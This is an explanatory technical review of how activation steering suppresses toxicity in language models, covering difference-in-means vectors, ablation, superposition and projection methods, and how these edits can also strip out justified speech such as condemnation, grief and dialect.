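# Suppressing toxicity inside language models and the loss of justified speech

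## How toxicity is suppressed inside a model, and what counts as justified speech

A language model is a program that continues text. It learns from web pages, which include insults, threats and slurs, so it can produce those too. To reduce this, developers can retrain the model, filter its output, or put instructions in the prompt. Activation steering instead leaves the trained model as it is and changes the numbers it computes while writing. Researchers look for a pattern in those numbers that accompanies toxic text, then weaken or remove it. The same pattern may also accompany anger, swearing, dialect or moral condemnation. If so, steering a model away from abuse can also suppress speech that is harsh for good reason.

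In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) ask how much steering a model needs. One of their test prompts is a chat log in which a user named Xerose swears about rich kids and wonders how to ask someone out. Without steering, the model continues the log with Xerose writing "i dont know what to do with my life" and then "im so fucking depressed". With steering, the first message stays the same and the second becomes "im so tired of this". A classifier puts the toxicity probability of the unsteered text at 0.17 and of the steered text below 0.0001.

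The new version loses the reference to depression along with the swearword, so someone who was telling a friend about a serious state of mind now sounds fed up. The original insulted nobody, and its toxicity score of 0.17 is well below 0.5, the usual cut-off for calling a text toxic. But Eshraghi and colleagues measure success as the average fall in the classifier's score, so the change counts as an improvement of 0.17.

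The paper includes this one sample to illustrate toxicity reduction and doesn't name the model that produced it. A second steered run, with the intervention switched on at random for about half the tokens, also produced "im so tired of this", which makes pure chance a little less likely. But a single prompt isn't enough to show whether steering tends to remove talk of depression or whether this continuation happened to go another way.

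### Tokens, layers, activations and directions

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of layers. Each layer updates a token's list by adding numbers computed from that list and the lists of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

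An activation is the list of numbers that a model holds at a given layer for a given token. *One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, 2026) steers Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, away from toxicity. This model has 26 layers, and each activation has 2,304 numbers, so one can picture it as a point in a space of 2,304 dimensions. A direction is an arrow in that space that researchers take to stand for some trait. To measure how far an activation h lies along a direction v, they use the dot product, h·v, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If v has length one, h·v is the distance along the arrow, and researchers read a large value as a strong presence of the trait.

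That reading depends on a hypothesis, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes as the assumption that features such as refusal, emotion or sentiment occupy a low-dimensional structure in activation space. Steering often works, which is some evidence for the hypothesis but weaker evidence that a direction represents only the trait it is labelled with.

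The commonest way to find an arrow is to subtract one average from another:

v = (average activation on toxic texts) − (average activation on non-toxic texts)

Makarov computes this difference-in-means vector from 2,000 comments that human raters had labelled toxic and 2,000 that had no toxicity label of any kind, all from a public collection released by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Comments flagged only as obscene or insulting fall into neither set. Excluding them makes the contrast clean, but it also removes the comments most likely to show the difference between swearing and abuse. The vector captures anything that differs on average between the two sets, whether or not anyone would call it toxicity.

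Steering also requires choosing a layer. Makarov steers mainly at the model's halfway point, layer 13 in Gemma-2-2B. Other researchers compute a candidate vector at each of many layers and token positions, then keep one.

Eshraghi and colleagues get their direction from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature stands for something a person could name. They ran 300 highly toxic prompts and 300 mild ones through the autoencoder, picked the ten features whose average strength differed most between the two sets, and added up those features' directions. So the vector that turned "depressed" into "tired" was also a single direction built from a contrast between toxic and non-toxic text.

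### Subtracting a direction and removing it

Steering away from toxicity subtracts a fixed amount of the direction from the activation:

h′ = h − αv

The number α sets the strength. When v is the raw difference in means, α = 1 moves every activation by the full distance between the toxic and the non-toxic average. (Some papers point the arrow the other way and add it, which comes to the same thing.) Ablation instead removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

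h′ = h − (h·v)v, with v of unit length

Suppose an activation had only two numbers and the first measured toxicity, so that v = (1, 0). Steering with α = 2 changes a toxic activation (3, 4) to (1, 4) and a harmless one (0, 4) to (−2, 4). Ablation gives (0, 4) for both. Steering moves the harmless activation as far as the toxic one, to a value it may never have taken during training, while ablation leaves it unchanged.

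In real activations, ordinary text also has a nonzero average position along v, and ablation sets that to zero too. A variant adds back the average amount found in non-toxic examples. *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for this variant along with the two above, which it borrows from work on language.

In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) give a mathematical reason for preferring the plain shift. They prove that adding the non-toxic mean minus the toxic mean is the smallest change, in squared distance, that makes the average toxic activation equal to the average non-toxic one. This is steering by the difference in means with α = 1. The proof applies to a function that moves only the toxic activations. Makarov's intervention, like most, shifts the activations at every token, so the proof doesn't guarantee that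 its change is minimal.

Singh and colleagues also argue against erasing toxicity, which aims to prevent any linear classifier from recovering the concept. They suggest that erasure might leave a model unable to tell toxic text from non-toxic text, and might even lead it to write more toxic text. If they are right, this matters for justified speech too, because a model that cannot recognise hate would struggle to respond to it.

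### How toxicity is scored

Most research on toxic text takes its definition, directly or indirectly, from Perspective API, a free scoring service that Jigsaw launched in 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the conversation. The service also gives separate scores for insult, profanity, threat, identity attack and a few other attributes. Its last day will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

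The definition covers how a comment strikes a reader but not whether the writer had cause to make it. An angry, accurate accusation can meet the definition because it can be rude and drive its target out of the conversation. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 241 papers that use or study the service, reports that human raters were given a looser rule. The public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the raters' instructions allowed the label for either one alone. The classifier then scores a short text without the speaker, the target or the preceding conversation, so the same words get the same score whether they start an attack or respond to one.

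Researchers also disagree about what the score, which runs from 0 to 1, means. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) treats it as the probability that a text is toxic and sets the threshold at 0.5. *Insult Politics in the Age of Social Media* (Motte, 2025) treats it as the share of people who would find the text toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject both readings because Jigsaw adjusted the scores against an artificial set of texts, half toxic and half not, which no real conversation resembles. They argue that a score of 0.17 reflects the model's confidence under that assumed mixture and does not mean that 17 in 100 readers would object.

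RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset built by Gehman and colleagues, is the standard toxicity test for language models. They took sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, drew 25,000 from each of four bands of Perspective score, and cut each sentence in half. The first half is the prompt, and the model being tested writes an ending. About 22,000 of the 100,000 prompts count as toxic themselves, with a score of 0.5 or higher. Given 25 attempts at each prompt, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produced at least one toxic ending for 48% of the non-toxic prompts and 88% of the toxic ones.

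Three of the researchers checked the scores by hand. Their judgements agreed with Perspective's on 88% of 100 web documents (correlation 0.83), but on only 80% of 100 texts written by GPT-2 (correlation 0.65). Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, cite the 88% to support the 0.5 threshold. The 80% is the relevant figure for steering experiments, because a machine wrote all the text being scored.

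Many recent steering studies use open classifiers that researchers can run themselves. Makarov's main classifier, toxic-bert, was trained on the same Jigsaw comments used to build the steering vector, so the vector may remove exactly what the classifier detects. Makarov adds three other judges to reduce this risk. Hartmann and colleagues point out that toxic-bert's documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) pairs a classifier with a second language model that acts as judge.

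Studies also measure toxicity differently, which affects how much harsh but harmless speech counts toward the result. Makarov averages the scores of all continuations. *GAPS* (2026) samples ten continuations per prompt and reports the share that a classifier labels toxic. Gehman and colleagues look at the most toxic of 25. With a cut-off of 0.5, the Xerose line would not have counted toward a toxicity rate, because its original score was below the cut-off. When scores are averaged, every such line that loses its swearword makes the method look better.

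### The kinds of justified speech

Justified speech, as the term is used here, is speech that a toxicity detector or direction responds to but that a competent reader judges appropriate in its context. Both halves are needed. A polite complaint that no detector notices is in no danger, and an insult does not become justified because its author was angry. Six kinds recur in the research:

- Condemning a wrong: "The guards who beat that boy are cowards, and they belong in prison."
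- Answering hate, or counterspeech. Someone posts that refugees are vermin, and another user replies: "Calling people vermin is disgusting. You should be ashamed."
- Quoting or explaining a slur. A dictionary note says that "cripple" was once an ordinary description and is now an insult.
- Swearing in distress: "Mum died this morning and I don't know what the fuck to do."
- Dialect, where the wording departs from the standard language and offends nobody: "We ain't never had no trouble with them folks."
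- Reclaimed words, which a group once had thrown at it and now uses for itself, as when a lesbian tells her friends she will see them at the Dyke March.

The examples risk being suppressed for different reasons. The condemnation and the reply to the hateful post are hostile to someone, but the conduct they respond to justifies them. The dictionary note contains an offensive word without using it against anyone. The swearword in the message about a death has no target. The dialect sentence should never have looked toxic, although Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective disproportionately flags African-American English. A method could therefore protect one kind of justified speech and damage another. For example, a method that spared every sentence without swearwords would save the condemnation of the guards but still lose the message about a death.

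People disagree about which speech is toxic. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people about comments drawn at random from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. People who had experienced harassment, and members of groups historically at risk of it, such as LGBTQ+ people and young adults, were more likely to flag a comment as toxic. This complicates the defence of harsh speech, because LGBTQ+ users have the most to lose when a model drops reclaimed words but are also more likely than others to want a random hostile comment removed. The "competent reader" in the definition therefore stands for several readers who may disagree, so a study should report how its raters split on borderline cases.

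Changing the definition of toxicity helps with some of this. Motte scored three million tweets by members of the US Congress with Perspective, and had a language model label them under a custom definition that excludes respectful criticism, even when strongly put. The two measures correlate highly, but the distinction can still matter, because a high correlation over millions of mostly ordinary tweets can hide frequent disagreement on the few that fiercely condemn something. Deciding how to treat condemnation that is disrespectful but deserved is harder than exempting respectful criticism.

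### Refusal, blandness and damaged text

A steered model can fail to produce justified speech in three ways, and they need different measurements.

A model whose toxicity has been suppressed may refuse justified requests, such as a question about what a slur means and why it hurts. Refusals are easy to count, but many toxicity experiments are unlikely to find them because they use models without the later training that teaches a model to decline. Saglam and Kalogerias deliberately choose such models because these models turn toxic more readily. Their results therefore give almost no evidence about whether a steered chat assistant would refuse more often.

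The model may write something blander and less forceful that is still fluent and on topic, as in the Xerose log. One of Makarov's prompts opens with someone calling a man named Ryan a complete idiot. The unsteered model repeats the insult twice, and its text gets a toxicity score of 0.925. When steered by the difference in means, the model has a former president call him "a very good person" who is nonetheless an idiot in his handling of the matter, and the score falls to 0.505. Many readers would prefer that version. The example is not typical, because Makarov selected it to show a case where another method lowered the score much further. Over-suppression is the loss of justified speech through an intervention aimed at toxic speech, so softening counts as over-suppression only if the original was justified, and a toxicity score can't be used to determine whether it was.

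The usual quality checks do not settle it either. They include perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* measures perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences and on the model's own output. "im so tired of this" can have low perplexity because it is ordinary English, and a model that had lost every angry word could still do well on MMLU.

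The model may instead write worse text in general. Pushing activations far from their normal range breaks grammar and causes repetition, and broken text tends to score as less toxic. At high strength, one variant Makarov tested continued a prompt with fragments such as "of the. the. of the." and received a toxicity score of 0.002. Perplexity can miss this damage because a loop of short words is easy to predict. On Gemma-2-2B, that variant's median perplexity fell from 7.0 to 6.5 as the steering got stronger and the text got worse. Makarov caught the problem by counting repeated four-word sequences. Eshraghi and colleagues had to add corrections to keep their steered text readable, including one that restores each activation to its original length. In their test on Gemma-2-2B, the corrections lowered perplexity from about 82 to 30.

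General damage is the easiest of the three to mistake for a loss of justified speech. At strength 3, plain difference-in-means steering cut the average toxicity of Gemma-2-2B's continuations of toxic prompts from 0.167 to 0.025. But every method Makarov tried at that strength also raised perplexity on non-toxic prompts by 23% to 37%. A model damaged this way would probably write worse recipes as well as worse condemnations. Before attributing the worse condemnations to the toxicity direction, an experimenter has to show that they declined more than the recipes did.

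## Theory: why one direction can carry several traits

Steering a model away from toxicity could weaken its condemnations more than its recipes for three reasons. The model may hold more features than it has dimensions, so even unrelated features overlap. The texts that researchers compare to find a toxicity direction may differ in anger as well as abuse. And abuse and anger may be so closely related that training gives them similar directions. All three produce entanglement, which means that reading or changing the representation of one trait also reads or changes that of another. Better data removes only the entanglement caused by the choice of texts.

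### Superposition: more features than dimensions

Most theories of steering start from the assumption that an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions:

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i, an arrow of length one, and xᵢ is the strength with which the feature is present. Taking the dot product with wᵢ recovers that strength, but with an error:

h·wᵢ = xᵢ + Σⱼ xⱼ(wⱼ·wᵢ), summed over every other feature j

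The second term is interference, which disappears if all the directions are perpendicular. But a space of d dimensions has room for at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so if a model has more than d features, some of their directions must overlap. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three properties that can change independently. Each can have its own perpendicular axis in three dimensions, but in two dimensions at least one pair of axes can't be perpendicular, and moving along one axis in that pair changes the reading on the other.

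In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained one to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were rarely active, it stored extra features in overlapping directions. Rare features seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere, and the network's last step, a ReLU, filtered out much of the remaining interference. A ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and, with a negative offset, small positive ones too. Networks without a ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions. Elhage and colleagues say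 it is very unclear how far their findings extend to real networks.

Even if they extend fully, accidental overlap should be small. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B typically have a dot product of about 0.02 (1/√2,304). Ablating one lowers the reading of the other by the square of that number, about 0.04%. Interference from many features at once can add up to more, but it would be as likely to affect recipes as condemnations.

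In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) distinguish this accidental sharing, which they call incidental interference, from structural interference. Incidental interference occurs when a model reuses the same dimensions for features that almost never occur together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, and uses context to tell them apart. Structural interference occurs when features share dimensions because they are related, as the days of the week are. Abuse and anger often appear in the same comments, so they are poor candidates for incidental sharing. If crowding were the main problem, steering against abuse would be about as likely to damage a passage on marine biology as to damage a justified rebuke.

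### What the contrast data add

The same sum shows what a difference-in-means vector contains. Substituting it for h in both averages gives

v = Σᵢ (average xᵢ in toxic texts − average xᵢ in non-toxic texts) wᵢ

The vector v is the sum of the directions of all features whose average strength differs between the toxic and non-toxic comments, each weighted by that difference. For a feature that is either present or absent, the weight is the difference in frequency. If swearing occurs in 60% of the toxic comments and 5% of the others, its direction gets a weight of 0.55, whether or not the swearing hurt anyone. A feature equally common in both sets cancels out. A feature more common in the non-toxic set gets a negative weight, so if those comments contain more standard spelling, subtracting v pushes the model towards standard spelling and away from dialect.

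Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured how much an irrelevant difference between examples can affect steering. For ten concepts from a steering benchmark, they built one set of examples with a natural mix of topics and another of equal size in which about 90% came from a single cluster of topics. The vector computed from the skewed set had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction. (The cosine is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one, so 1 means they point the same way.) The skew lowered the steering score by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583, so the topic contamination accounts for the whole loss. The researchers created this skew deliberately, and few real datasets are so lopsided in topic, but a set of toxic comments probably contains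 far more anger than a set of inoffensive ones.

In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) give an example without planted contamination. They contrasted answers that a safety dataset rates as most harmful with answers it rates as safe. They paired each activation from the harmful answers with a similar one from the safe answers, rather than only averaging, and trained a small sparse autoencoder to rebuild the differences between the pairs from 16 directions. They then added each direction to the model's activations and had a second language model describe how the output changed. In Llama-3.1-8B, at the layer halfway through the model, six distinct directions remained after filtering. Some concern hacking, disinformation and the grooming of victims. Another makes the model state that the request is illegal or prohibited. Similar directions appeared in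 three of the four combinations of model and layer they examined.

A vector meant to represent harmful text therefore also contained an objection to harmful text, presumably because writing about crimes often mentions that they are crimes. Subtracting the vector to make a model safer might remove the objection along with the harm. This is an inference, because the descriptions come from adding the directions, and it depends on a language model having described them correctly. Hiramatsu and colleagues also measured how similar the added concepts were across different instructions. For that layer of Llama, average similarity was 0.193 with the whole vector and 0.551 with the separate directions, though part of the improvement came from filtering out inconsistent candidates. How mixed a vector is can vary from layer to layer. In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the whole vector scored higher than the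 average of its parts because it mostly represented cyberattacks there.

Changing the formula for a steering vector doesn't fix a problem in the examples used to compute it. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes models that almost always answer "contradiction" when they judge a contradictory pair of sentences correctly and "entailment" when they get it wrong. A vector that contrasts successes with failures will therefore capture a preference for one answer word, along with anything it captures about reasoning. Using the main axis of variation in the contrasting activations instead of the difference in means led to the same failure.

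Sometimes almost no examples show one trait without the other. When *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) plots training examples by warmth and sycophancy, the region for warm but not sycophantic text is nearly empty, even after a correction that makes the two directions perpendicular. For toxicity, the equivalent would be text that is angry but not abusive. Makarov's two sets of Jigsaw comments may also contain little of it, because both exclude comments flagged only as obscene or insulting.

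Filtering the vector helps with some contamination, but it may not remove anger. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the autoencoder features whose average strength differs most between the two sets and discards the rest as noise. With the best setting for each concept, this raised the success rate of difference-in-means steering in Llama-3.1-8B from 16% to 26% for sycophancy and from 38% to 46% for coordination between AI systems, but lowered it from 34% to 32% for refusal. With 50 test prompts per concept, the gains amount to five and four prompts. Because the filter keeps the features that differ most, it would also keep anger if the toxic set were much angrier than the neutral one.

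Xenos and colleagues propose a method that uses more than two classes of text. It finds directions along which the target class varies more than the other classes do, and keeps only the part of the vector that lies in them. Under the planted skew it scored 0.543 without being given the topics. If the method were applied to toxicity, the other classes could include condemnation, grief and dialect, and it would then remove directions prominent in those texts from the vector. Xenos and colleagues tested it on topics, personality, emotions and truthfulness, so it is unknown whether it would protect justified speech.

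### Traits that training stores together

Even with perfectly balanced examples, the overlap within the model itself would remain. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) explain why training might produce such overlap between related traits. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appear in each of 1.6 million Wikipedia passages, and trained a small network to store each record in far fewer than 10,000 numbers. Elhage and colleagues had mostly used features that occur independently, where overlap makes reconstruction less accurate. But real words occur in groups, so overlap can help. "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same passage, so if their directions point partly the same way, the presence of one helps to reconstruct the other.

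The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the record, but did much better in ordinary passages, where related words were also present. In 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles", the surrounding words made its reconstruction more accurate. Storing related features together also takes smaller weights. A network that gives each of n features its own direction needs squared weights that add up to about n, while one that stores m shared patterns needs only about m. Developers commonly train language models with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and Prieto and colleagues found that related words clustered more when they used it.

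Abusive comments are often angry, and the same quarrels produce both abuse and anger. If the two traits behave like "December" and "Christmas", a model would have a reason to give them overlapping directions. This argument is an analogy, because the experiment used single words in a network far simpler than a language model. The directions for the months also moved towards right angles as the researchers gave their network more room, so a larger model might separate traits that a smaller one combines.

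### A worked example with two traits

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose activations have only two dimensions, with abuse along t = (1, 0) and anger along g = (0.6, 0.8). Both arrows have length one and their dot product is 0.6, so the traits overlap considerably. The toxic texts contain on average 1 unit more abuse than the neutral texts and 0.8 units more anger. The difference-in-means vector is then

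v = t + 0.8g = (1.48, 0.64)

A justified sentence with an anger of 1 and no abuse has activation g, so its anger reading is g·g = 1. The squared length of v is 2.6 and g·v is 1.4, so ablating v lowers the anger reading by 1.4² ÷ 2.6, or about 0.75, leaving about 0.25. If the researchers had found the true abuse direction, t, and ablated that instead, the activation would have changed from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8), with an anger reading of 0.64.

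To spare the anger completely, they could remove only the part of t that is perpendicular to g:

t − 0.6g = (0.64, −0.48), or u = (0.8, −0.6) after scaling to length one

This procedure is orthogonalisation. Since u·g = 0, the angry sentence doesn't change. But a purely abusive sentence, (1, 0), becomes (0.36, 0.48), which still has an abuse reading of 0.36.

| What the edit removes | Anger reading of the angry sentence | Abuse reading of the abusive sentence |
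|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| The estimated direction v | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| The true abuse direction t | 0.64 | 0 |
| The part of t perpendicular to g | 1 | 0.36 |

Contaminated data and real overlap contribute separately to the loss. If t and g were perpendicular, ablating t + 0.8g would still cut the anger reading to 0.61, purely because the toxic texts were angrier. Balancing anger between the two sets would fix that. In the original example, balancing raises the remaining anger only from 0.25 to 0.64, because ablating t still removes 0.36 of the anger reading, the square of the overlap. Orthogonalising leaves the same fraction of the abuse, 0.36.

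Subtracting v with α = 1, instead of ablating it, lowers every sentence's anger reading by g·v = 1.4. The angry sentence ends up at −0.4, and a recipe with no anger in it ends up at −1.4.

### Ways around the trade-off

The trade-off in the table applies to ablation that removes one direction at right angles, but some other linear edits avoid it. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, use an oblique projection, which slides each activation along the direction to be removed until it reaches a chosen line or plane. They choose this line or plane so that no linear classifier can detect the unwanted concept, and so that the covariance between the activations and a second label, the one to keep, is unchanged. Among all linear edits that meet both conditions, theirs changes the activations least on average.

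In the two-trait example, such a projection slides activations along t until they lie on the line through g:

h′ = h − t(u·h)/(u·t)

This map sends (x, y) to (0.75y, y). The abusive sentence (1, 0) becomes (0, 0), while the angry sentence (0.6, 0.8) is unchanged, even though the two directions overlap.

The edit has a price, which other features pay. Let grief lie along (0, 1), so that a sentence of pure grief has no abuse reading. The projection moves it to (0.75, 1) and gives it an abuse reading of 0.75. Protecting grief as well as anger is impossible here, because abuse can be written as a combination of the two:

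t = (5/3)g − (4/3)(0, 1)

A linear edit that leaves anger and grief unchanged also leaves every linear combination of them unchanged, so it can't remove abuse if abuse is such a combination. Holstege and colleagues rule out this case in their theorem by assuming that no part of the unwanted concept lies within the directions to be kept. That assumption might fail in a real model if abuse consisted largely of hostility and contempt, and justified condemnation needed both. No linear edit could then remove the abuse and keep the hostility and contempt.

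A space of 2,304 dimensions has room to protect many traits, but researchers need labelled examples of each one, as well as examples of abuse without those traits. If they project along the contaminated v instead of t while keeping g, a purely abusive sentence comes out as −0.8g, or negative anger. Holstege and colleagues tested the method mainly on gender, for example by removing it from biographies while keeping information about the person's profession. In those tests, the method did less damage to the main task than earlier methods.

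Subtraction can separate the traits in the same way. Subtracting (1, −0.75) lowers every abuse reading by 1 and leaves every anger reading unchanged. This arrow has a length of 1.25, compared with 1 for t. The length grows quickly as the traits get closer, reaching about 3.2 at an overlap of 0.95. Longer shifts move activations further from their normal range, where steered text tends to break down. That may be why *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports much weaker steering after forcing personality directions to be perpendicular.

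### What least-squares affine steering guarantees

An affine edit multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a vector. Shifts, ablation and oblique projection are all affine edits. Singh and colleagues proved that, of all affine edits to toxic activations that make the toxic and non-toxic means equal, shifting by the difference in means changes the activations least, in squared distance. Equal means are a useful target because of an earlier theorem on concept erasure, which shows that when two classes have the same mean, no linear classifier can separate them better than a constant guess.

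That guarantee creates a problem for justified speech. If the toxic and non-toxic means are equal, they are equal along every direction, including the one for anger and any for swearing or dialect. After the shift, formerly toxic activations therefore have on average exactly as much anger as the neutral texts, however calm those were. The edit is the smallest one that meets the condition, but the condition requires removing every average difference between the sets. Matching the means also allows large changes to individual sentences, since it constrains only the average.

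The shift doesn't change the spread of the activations, so a non-linear classifier may still detect toxicity. Singh and colleagues therefore derive a second edit that matches the covariance as well as the mean, by stretching and rotating the toxic activations until they have the same spread as the non-toxic ones. They tested both edits on GPT-2 Large by sampling 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts and averaging the highest toxicity score per prompt. The shift lowered that average from 0.39 to 0.33 and raised perplexity from 24.7 to 28.0. The second edit lowered the average to 0.29 and raised perplexity to 30.7. The shift thus left most of the measured toxicity in the text, even though it makes toxicity linearly undetectable in the activations it was fitted to. Singh and colleagues suggest that one possible reason is that they fitted the edits to the last token of complete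 sentences but applied them at each step of generation.

Measuring the size of a change by the distance between activations is also open to question, because that distance can be a poor guide to difference in meaning. If a model choosing between "ashamed" and "sorry" gives "ashamed" a probability of 52.5%, a tiny shift in its activations can make "sorry" more likely. In another sentence, where "ashamed" has a probability of 99.97%, a shift ten times as large may leave the choice almost certain.

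Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that there is no reason to expect ordinary distance to measure off-target change, meaning change in behaviours other than the intended one. They instead measure how much the model's next-word probabilities change, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For the prompt "He is my", a change from male to female should ideally move the probability of "father" to "mother" and leave that of "friend" unchanged. Park and colleagues prove that a method they call dual steering comes as close to this ideal as possible. It adds the concept's direction to the average vector of the predicted words, then finds the activation that corresponds to the result.

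A comparison of the methods on Gemma-3-4B used an unfinished sentence about what it costs taxpayers "to build and", and steered the next word from verbs such as "maintain" to forms such as "maintains". During the shift, ordinary addition gave much of the probability to the unrelated word "to", while dual steering moved probability directly from one verb form to the other.

The proof applies to representations that the model converts directly into word probabilities, whereas toxicity steering usually takes place in middle layers. It also assumes that the right direction for the concept is already known, so steering along a direction that mixes abuse with anger would still change both. The guarantee about off-target change requires pairs of words that differ only in the concept. "Father" and "mother" fit this requirement fairly well, but it is harder to find a non-toxic partner for "cowards"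 in a sentence about guards who beat a boy, because a milder word would also weaken the accusation.

### Where fixed linear edits are a poor model

Later layers process the dot product further. If they respond to anger only above some threshold, as the ReLU in the toy networks does, a partial loss of anger can become total or have no effect. With a threshold of 0.3, an anger reading of 0.64 still gets through, but a reading of 0.25 counts as no anger. The overlap between directions therefore shows which traits are at risk, but not how much of the anger will be missing from the finished sentence.

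A trait may also need several directions. In *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out that applying the same shift to every input is the smallest change that moves one bell-shaped cloud of activations onto another only if both clouds have the same shape. In two open models, they found clusters within a single concept, which grouped similar kinds of harmful instruction together. Their method matches clusters between the two sets of activations and gives each input a blend of the corresponding shifts, weighted by its nearness to each cluster. Such an edit could in principle treat a threat differently from a rebuke. It reduced toxic output more than earlier methods without harming perplexity or performance on other tasks, but those measures don't assess justified speech separately.

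The same direction can have different effects in different contexts. Gao and colleagues argue that the concepts already present in a text affect how it responds to steering, so two vectors equally well aligned with the target can have different effects. They also prove that the difference between two activations isn't enough to determine which mixture of concepts produced it. Their experiments on 100 concepts fit this account. If it holds for toxicity, the same vector could weaken one condemnation and leave another with similar wording intact, and a few sample outputs would be little help in predicting its effect on either.

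Two steering directions can be nearly perpendicular at the layer where researchers intervene and still lead to the same behaviour through later layers. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), no two of the five steering vectors had a cosine above 0.086, yet steering one trait also changed behaviour associated with others.

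## Evidence from reading activations: anger, swearing and moral judgement

If training gives related traits overlapping directions, researchers can look for the overlap by reading a model's activations before changing anything. Two studies do this for traits needed for harsh but justified speech. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for anger and 170 other emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether models confuse moral goodness with good grammar or a high price. Neither study computed a toxicity direction, so any conclusion about detoxification drawn from them is an inference.

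### Building the emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters who feel a given emotion. It wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotion words, about 205,000 in all. They told it not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the feeling through behaviour, thoughts and dialogue. In one story, the angry narrator had asked a neighbour three times to trim a tree before it fell and made a hole in the narrator's roof.

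The researchers then ran the stories back through the model. They averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and computed

v(anger) = (average activation on angry stories) − (average activation across all the emotions)

This is close to the difference-in-means method for toxicity, but the contrast is better balanced. Every emotion has stories on the same 100 topics, so the effects of topic largely cancel out.

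The vectors still sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers recorded activations on emotionless dialogues and found the main axes along which they varied, enough to account for half the variance. They then removed the part of each emotion vector that lay along those axes. The main findings also held without this step. Most of the readings come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

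### What makes the "angry" vector active

The researchers found which tokens each vector raises or lowers by passing it directly through the model's last step, which turns an activation into a score for every token. The five tokens that the "angry" vector raises most are "anger", "angry", "rage", "fury" and "fucking". The "happy" and "calm" vectors each lower "fucking" the most. The paper prints five of the angry stories, and none of them contains a swearword. The link between anger and swearing therefore probably comes from the model's training rather than the wording of the examples, in which case choosing better examples wouldn't remove it.

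The "angry" vector also responds to injustice. In one prompt, a user explains that a coworker took credit for the user's work for months and has just been promoted for it. The user writes "I want to scream" but never mentions anger. At the last token before the model's reply, the vector is active, meaning that the model's activation has a large component along it. The stories used to build the vector may have helped to link it to injustice. Characters in angry stories usually have a grievance, so an average over those stories picks up grievance as well as anger.

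The "angry" vector can also be active when a model refuses a request. In transcripts from reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good answers, Sofroniew and colleagues found it active where the model refused to design features meant to exploit children's brain development. In a separate test, a user wanted features to "maximize engagement" among young, lower-income players who were spending heavily on a mobile game with an element of chance. The vector was active while the model listed the harms in its private reasoning, somewhat less active during the refusal itself, and much less active when the model offered other help. The transcript doesn't show whether the early activity contributes to the model's judgement. If it does, reducing it could weaken the judgement before any harsh word appears.

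The same vector is therefore active for a swearword, a response to injustice and a justified refusal. The researchers chose these transcripts from those with the highest readings, so they don't show how often justified speech activates the vector. Most of the high readings in the training transcripts came from role-play or emotional material in the prompt.

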